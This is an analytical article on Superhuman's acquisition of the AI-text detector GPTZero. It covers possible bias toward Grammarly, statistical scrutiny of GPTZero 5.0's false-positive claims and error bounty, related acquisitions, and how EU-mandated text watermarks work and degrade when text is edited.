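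Two things should discourage the company from favouring Grammarly in GPTZero's results. Grammarly relies on other companies' language models, so its text probably resembles text from ChatGPT or its competitors, and a detector would struggle to let Grammarly's text through without also missing theirs. Schools could also switch to another product if they found that GPTZero was biased, and Pangram has a strong incentive to look for proof. These seem like decent protections against crude favouritism, such as a rule that exempts Grammarly's text. They are weaker against a gradual change in what counts as AI writing, because a competitor could object to the new definition but could hardly call it an error.

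The companies answer the objection by saying that readers and writers both need such tools. Superhuman says that readers want to know where a text came from, that writers want to know their work "reflects their original voice", and that its products address "both sides of the equation". GPTZero adds that authenticity should be something people carry with them as they read and write, instead of "a finite verdict".

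Superhuman's reply describes the market well and works for honest writers, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns writers who want to hide their use of AI. Someone who wrote an essay unaided wants the reader to believe that, and the reader wants to know whether it's true, so a detector and a writing record can help both. A writer hiding their use of AI wants the reader not to find out, and a company that sells to both has to decide whose interests to put first. The reply would be stronger if Superhuman had said how it would decide, for example by giving the detection team control over its own thresholds.

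### What would count as evidence of bias

In June the objection could only be about incentives, because Superhuman had not yet had time to change anything. Later versions of the detector can be tested for favouritism without much difficulty.

A researcher could take several hundred human texts from before ChatGPT and have Grammarly and a few competing tools polish each one, with the same instructions. After discarding versions that changed much more or less than the others, the researcher would save the rest and run them through both an old and a new version of GPTZero. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

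| Who polished the text | Flagged by the version before the deal | Flagged by a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 40% | 15% |
| Competing tools | 40% | 35% |

The later version is more lenient with everyone, which could be a sensible change of policy. But the rate fell by 25 percentage points for Grammarly and only 5 for its competitors, and that 20-point difference would need explaining. A change in how Grammarly edits can't explain it, because both versions were tested on the same saved texts. A test with only about 350 texts in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%.

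Even a clear gap could have an innocent cause. GPTZero had trained on text from common grammar-correction apps a year before the deal, and more training of that kind might improve its results on Grammarly's edits simply because it would have more examples of them. Running Pangram on the same texts would help identify the cause. If newer versions of Pangram also became more lenient with Grammarly's edits in particular, it would probably be because those edits are closer to human writing.

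The main obstacle is finding a baseline. Only GPTZero can supply its old versions, so outsiders need scores recorded at the time. Karr and colleagues provide some for Gemini, a competing tool. Comparable scores for Grammarly are harder to find. Saha and colleagues ran their 100 Grammarly-corrected reviews through Pangram but not GPTZero.

Grammarly's humanizer needs a separate test. If AI text it had rewritten got past GPTZero much more often than it got past Pangram, while other humanizers showed no such difference, then either GPTZero had been adjusted to let its owner's product through or the humanizer's developers had used GPTZero to refine it. The test couldn't show which, but a school would have good reason to avoid GPTZero in either case. Superhuman could make all of this much easier to check by keeping old versions of GPTZero available to researchers and publishing a dated list of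 changes to its labels.

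## After the deal: a new detector, a bounty for errors and further purchases

By late 2026, Superhuman and GPTZero still appeared to be running their detectors as separate products. In October, the menu on Grammarly's home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, listed Grammarly's own AI detector, followed by its humanizer, and did not mention GPTZero. GPTZero's website now links to Superhuman and Grammarly but also advertises its own grammar checker.

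Superhuman's main promise in June was to put GPTZero's tools into Superhuman Go, according to PrivSource's *Superhuman to Acquire GPTZero* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had done so, or that GPTZero had gained the promised connections to email programs and applicant-tracking software. Napier's *GPTZero vs Pangram* lists Canvas, Moodle and Google Classroom, which schools use to run courses, among the programs that work with GPTZero, but these connections may be older than the deal.

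The founders moved to Superhuman before the products did. Lichtenberg reported in October that they were leading the combined authenticity team. At that point Cui was a director of engineering at Superhuman and still GPTZero's chief technology officer. GPTZero had just over 20 million registered users, up from 19 million in June, and its annual recurring revenue was still $30 million. These figures are rounded, but they show no sign yet of the wider reach that was the main reason for the deal.

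### GPTZero 5.0 and its error rate

GPTZero launched version 5.0 of its detector in autumn 2026 and released an update, 5.0b, on 4 November. The company says 5.0 wrongly flags less than 0.03% of human texts as AI-written, or about 1 in 4,000. Napier puts the rate at about 1 in 50,000 for texts of more than 300 words. In the company's own test, an earlier version, 4.3b, wrongly flagged 3 of 4,000 human texts, or about 1 in 1,300.

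If both new rates are right, nearly all false positives must be on short texts. If half of all texts are longer than 300 words, for example, the shorter half would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,100 to bring the average to 1 in 4,000. That is about 24 times the rate for the longer half. A student's long essay would therefore be much less likely to be wrongly flagged than a short social media post.

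A false positive rate of 1 in 50,000 would make false accusations very rare. In Northern Illinois University's national example, it would cut false flags from 223,500 to about 450.

But it takes a very large test to establish a rate that low. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the probability of finding no errors among *n* human texts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 50,000, this probability falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 150,000. A company that tested 150,000 human texts and found no errors could therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1 in 50,000. If it found one error, it would need about 237,000 texts to make the same claim.

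GPTZero gives no sample size with the claim. The largest sample it reports for version 5.0 is 10,402 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, and the detector flagged none of them. The last column below shows the highest true error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with a test that found no errors.

| Human texts, none flagged | Number | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 914 | 1 in 305 |
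| Essays by students with disabilities | 1,172 | 1 in 390 |
| All the PERSUADE essays | 10,402 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Sample needed for the claim | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The PERSUADE result only just supports a rate below 0.03%, and only for school essays of that kind. To support the 1-in-50,000 claim, the sample would have to be 14 times larger. GPTZero may well have run a bigger test, since it has millions of documents, but outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing how many texts it used and what they were. Before version 5.0 came out, Pangram had already objected that GPTZero did not disclose how many documents it tested.

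Adam and Cui counted every "Mixed" verdict as a flag when they tested version 4.3b. If GPTZero's new false positive rates cover only "AI" verdicts, some of the improvement comes from the change in counting.

For people writing in a second language, GPTZero reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% on essays of at least 300 words, compared with 1.40% for Turnitin. The essays probably came from the three collections Napier names, ASAP 2.0, ICNALE and PELIC. If there were 3,000 essays, a result of no errors would still leave a true rate of 0.1% plausible. GPTZero also says it added representative texts to its training data to reduce bias against these writers. If those texts came from the same collections, the test was easier than a real classroom. Even a rate of 1 in 305, the most cautious reading of the PERSUADE result for English learners, would still be a large improvement on the detectors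 of 2023.

### Eleven benchmarks against Pangram

Napier compares version 5.0b with Pangram 4 on eleven benchmarks that other people built.

| Benchmark | Measure | GPTZero 5.0b | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sem-Detect | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | 100.00% | 95.50% |
| DetectRL | Average F1 | 97.34% | 95.30% |
| AI in peer review | Detection rate, basic prompt | 99.82% | 97.80% |
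| Epoch AI | Detection rate | 98.82% | 97.14% |
| Academic integrity abstracts | Detection rate, refined or regenerated text | 97.06% | 96.40% |
| GEDE | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 95.57% | 94.94% |
| GRiD | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 99.93% | 99.63% |
| MELD | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Chicago audit | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 100.00% | 100.00% |
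| VUB | Detection rate at an 80% threshold | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Human Detector | Detection rate | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Napier writes that GPTZero scored higher on each of these measures, and elsewhere the company claims to be the most accurate on nine of the eleven. In the table, GPTZero wins eight and ties three, and four of the wins are by less than one percentage point. Napier concedes that Pangram does better in languages other than English.

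The company chose which measure to report for each benchmark, and some of the choices favor GPTZero. Its worst result in the Chicago audit was on humanized text, but the new comparison uses only the audit's standard AI text, so it doesn't show whether GPTZero has fixed that weakness.

The Epoch AI result is more impressive. The percentages match 7 misses by GPTZero and 17 by Pangram out of 594 texts, presumably the 297 that models wrote from a short prompt and the 297 in which they imitated a particular author. In June, GPTZero had missed 34 of these by Epoch AI's count. Imitations had easily evaded both detectors, so this is real progress unless GPTZero trained on the texts in the meantime.

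The abstracts appear to be those Karr and colleagues used. In their August study, GPTZero flagged fewer than half of the rewritten abstracts and Pangram at most 80%. Both now score above 96%, though on a set that also includes abstracts the chatbot regenerated. Both scores rose so much that part of the increase probably comes from counting "Mixed" verdicts as flags.

Napier says that 5.0b is better than its predecessors at detecting polished text. This is some evidence that Superhuman hasn't made GPTZero more lenient towards Grammarly's customers, but it is weak because the published figures don't separate Grammarly's edits from those of other tools.

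### A bounty for false positives

GPTZero has also offered cash to anyone who can prove the detector wrong. A $1,000 prize goes to the first person to find a passage of at least 750 consecutive words, written in 2020 or earlier, that GPTZero 5.0 scores as 75% AI or more. The claimant has to show that the passage existed then and hasn't changed, for example with an archived web page, a printed book or the editing history of a Google Doc. Prizes of $100 each go to people who find published human writing of at least 300 words that also scores 75% or more.

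The rules exclude machine translation, repeated phrases and other "trick passages", and "Mixed results do not count". All nine false flags in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' 2023 test were hedged verdicts, so none would have won a prize under a rule like this. A student whose essay is rated "Mixed" may still have to explain it to a teacher.

Few students could claim a prize for an "AI" verdict either. Most of their essays are recent and unpublished, and one from 2020 would qualify only if it was long enough and the student could still prove its date. Professional writers face a similar problem. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on writers who say that editors' detectors falsely flagged their submissions. An editor who rejects a story because of a flag also keeps it from becoming a published example that GPTZero would pay for.

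Qualifying text may be unusually easy for the detector to classify. GPTZero trains on public collections that consist largely of the kind of old, published writing the bounty requires, so its training data may already include some of these passages, labeled "human".

GPTZero lists no accepted claims on the bounty's page. This suggests at most that errors on published prose are not common, because finding one may cost more than the $100 reward. Scanning a text cost about 5 cents in the Chicago audit. At that price, someone checking passages at random would spend an average of $2,500 to find one false positive if the rate is 1 in 50,000, and would break even only if the rate were about 1 in 2,000. GPTZero offers researchers free credits, which lowers the cost, and a clever searcher would start with formulaic writing instead of choosing at random.

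The bounty is most useful to authors who already know that GPTZero has flagged their published work. They don't have to search for an example, and the company gets one to learn from.

A third prize, of $1,000 a month, is for research that uses GPTZero, including blog posts and tests against other detectors. The prize could produce useful studies, but GPTZero picks the winners, so entrants have some reason to avoid embarrassing the company. GPTZero counts 255 published papers that have used its detector: 27 in 2023, 79 in 2024, 75 in 2025 and 74 so far in 2026.

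### Eye research and African novels

GPTZero's page for the bounty describes two recent studies by outside researchers. In *Large Language Model Authorship* (*Ophthalmology*, 2026), Fortenbach, Wu, Mungra and Van Gelder of the University of Washington tested four commercial detectors on control articles. GPTZero did best, so they used it on a sample of ophthalmology papers. By 2025, 25.7% of research articles and 21.6% of commentaries contained text that was likely AI-generated, and none of the authors had disclosed it.

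Testing the detectors before choosing one is good practice, and false positives can't explain a result that high. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, the true share among research articles would be about 25%. But readers can't tell from the figure how the authors used AI. A surgeon in Seoul who had a chatbot tidy up the English would probably count, and so would someone who had it write the whole discussion section. Readers may want to know about both, but they are very different kinds of non-disclosure.

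In the other study, Tuhin Chakrabarty tested GPTZero and Pangram for bias by running them on 187 novels that African and diaspora authors published between 2000 and 2026. GPTZero scored all of them as 0.0% AI, and Pangram scored only one above 1%. Chakrabarty concluded that the detectors were not biased against these writers.

For published fiction, that seems right. The detector flagged none of the 187 books. The true rate of flagged books could still be as high as 1.6%, but a novel contains far more text than an essay. If the average book has 80,000 words and the detector reads about 500 at a time, it checked about 30,000 passages across all 187 books. Passages from the same book resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 30,000 separate texts would, but the absence of any noticeable AI score is still striking.

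The result doesn't carry over easily to students. Novelists work hard to avoid predictable prose, and editors then revise it. The early detectors made errors on short exam answers by people with a limited English vocabulary, which is nearly the opposite kind of writing. The essays by English learners are better evidence for that group, though there were only 914.

### Fathom and Hoop

Superhuman went on to buy Fathom, an AI assistant that records and summarises meetings. PrivSource dates the purchase to 21 September. Superhuman wants to connect Fathom's notes and action items with email, documents and the agents in Superhuman Go, so that an assistant drafting a follow-up email can draw on what people said in the meeting.

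In December it bought Hoop, a New York company that three early executives of Trello, a project-management tool, had founded in 2022. Hoop read a user's email, Slack messages and meetings, picked out whatever the user had agreed to do, and turned it into a to-do list. Its team will build a similar product called Superhuman Tasks, which has opened a waiting list. AlleyWatch reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. (It also calls Rahul Vohra Superhuman's chief executive. Mehrotra held that job in June, so AlleyWatch may have been thinking of the email business, which Vohra ran before Grammarly bought it.)

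Hoop's founders said they sold because it was hard to get new users to open the app every day, analysing every message was expensive, and changes by other companies had cut off much of the Slack access the product needed. GPTZero was in better shape but may also have struggled, to a lesser degree, to get new users to open it every day. Superhuman offered both companies a place inside software that people already have open all day.

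Both purchases add to the part of Superhuman's business that produces text. AI writes Fathom's meeting summaries and the tasks that Superhuman's software extracts from emails. Superhuman can identify this text without a detector because its own software wrote it. It could record that the text is AI-generated, and European law now pushes AI companies towards doing something similar.

### Marking text at its source

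Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can recognise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, explains that organisations that publish content made with these systems have separate duties to disclose that they used AI. Models already on the market in August have a transition period. Providers usually mark text with a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see.

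| Company | Watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Gemini, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A method based on SynthID | Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex, at first only in the EU; optional for developers |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies its watermark worldwide because it can't reliably limit it to Europe, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic is also working on watermarks for its older models. OpenAI announced its watermarking plans in October, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports the company's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" SynthID and similar methods.

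Researchers published a method of this kind in 2023. In a simple version, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves, one of them favoured, and the split changes with the preceding words. The model picks from the favoured half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 will be favoured by chance, and the probability of 117 or more is only 1%. If the mark raises the average to 122, a detector that flags passages with 117 or more will catch about 80% of marked ones.

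OpenAI's published results are similar. Its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (tokens are words or parts of words) with a false-positive target of 1%, but detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

The simple version helps explain why. Replacing 50 of the 200 words removes the pattern from those 50, which lowers the average number of favoured words from 122 to about 116 and the detection rate to about 50%. Each replacement also disturbs the pattern in the words that follow, because the preceding words determine which words are favoured. If this depends on the previous two words, about 42% of the original pattern survives, the average falls to 109, and the detector catches about 15% of passages, close to OpenAI's 17%. OpenAI's actual method may differ, but any watermark of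 this type will lose a larger share of its pattern than the share of words changed.

Text length also limits watermarking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, as saying that watermarks harm the quality of only very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many emails and social media posts are shorter.

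### What watermarks would change for detectors

The main advantage of a watermark is that its false positives have little to do with how a person writes. A student who has never seen the key will use favoured words about half the time, regardless of their first language or how plain their prose is. The operator can also set the false-positive rate by calculation instead of estimating it from samples.

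That makes a watermark much more useful in combination with GPTZero than Grammarly's detector. A watermark's errors should be nearly independent of a trained detector's. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, all with a watermarked model, and that a school acts only when both GPTZero and the watermark indicate AI. If GPTZero has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the watermark's rates are 80% and 1%, the school would catch 76 of the AI essays and falsely accuse an honest student about once in every 11 such batches. If the cheating students changed a quarter of the words, the school would catch only about 16.

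A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key can only show how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The key can't confirm that a person wrote it or rule out another company's model, and it works less well on factual passages, which leave fewer choices of wording. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Schools would still need a detector like GPTZero's for all of these cases.

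Watermarks also have the same trouble with polished text as detectors do. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the AI Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, but Claude's watermark marks it, while a publisher can run an entirely AI-written article without a visible label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who writes a press release and has Claude translate it or clean it up. The result could carry the same mark as a release that Claude made up.

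This could affect Superhuman directly, because Grammarly relies on other companies' models. If Grammarly uses a watermarked model to rewrite a customer's paragraphs, the text may carry a watermark that Grammarly didn't add and the customer doesn't know about. Single corrections are probably too short to carry one. Grammarly's humanizer will also tend to erase existing watermarks when it rewords a chatbot's essay, whether or not Superhuman intends that, so Superhuman may be selling software that removes marks the law requires other companies to add.

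Watermarks could also help outsiders check GPTZero for favouritism. If GPTZero began to label text as human-written when Grammarly had generated it with a watermarked model, the model's maker could still identify much of it, and has no reason to protect Grammarly. But this depends on who can use the watermark detectors. Anthropic has promised to help others detect its marks, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a gradual rollout that starts with researchers. Teachers and editors may have to wait, and until then they will mostly have to rely on companies like GPTZero and Pangram.
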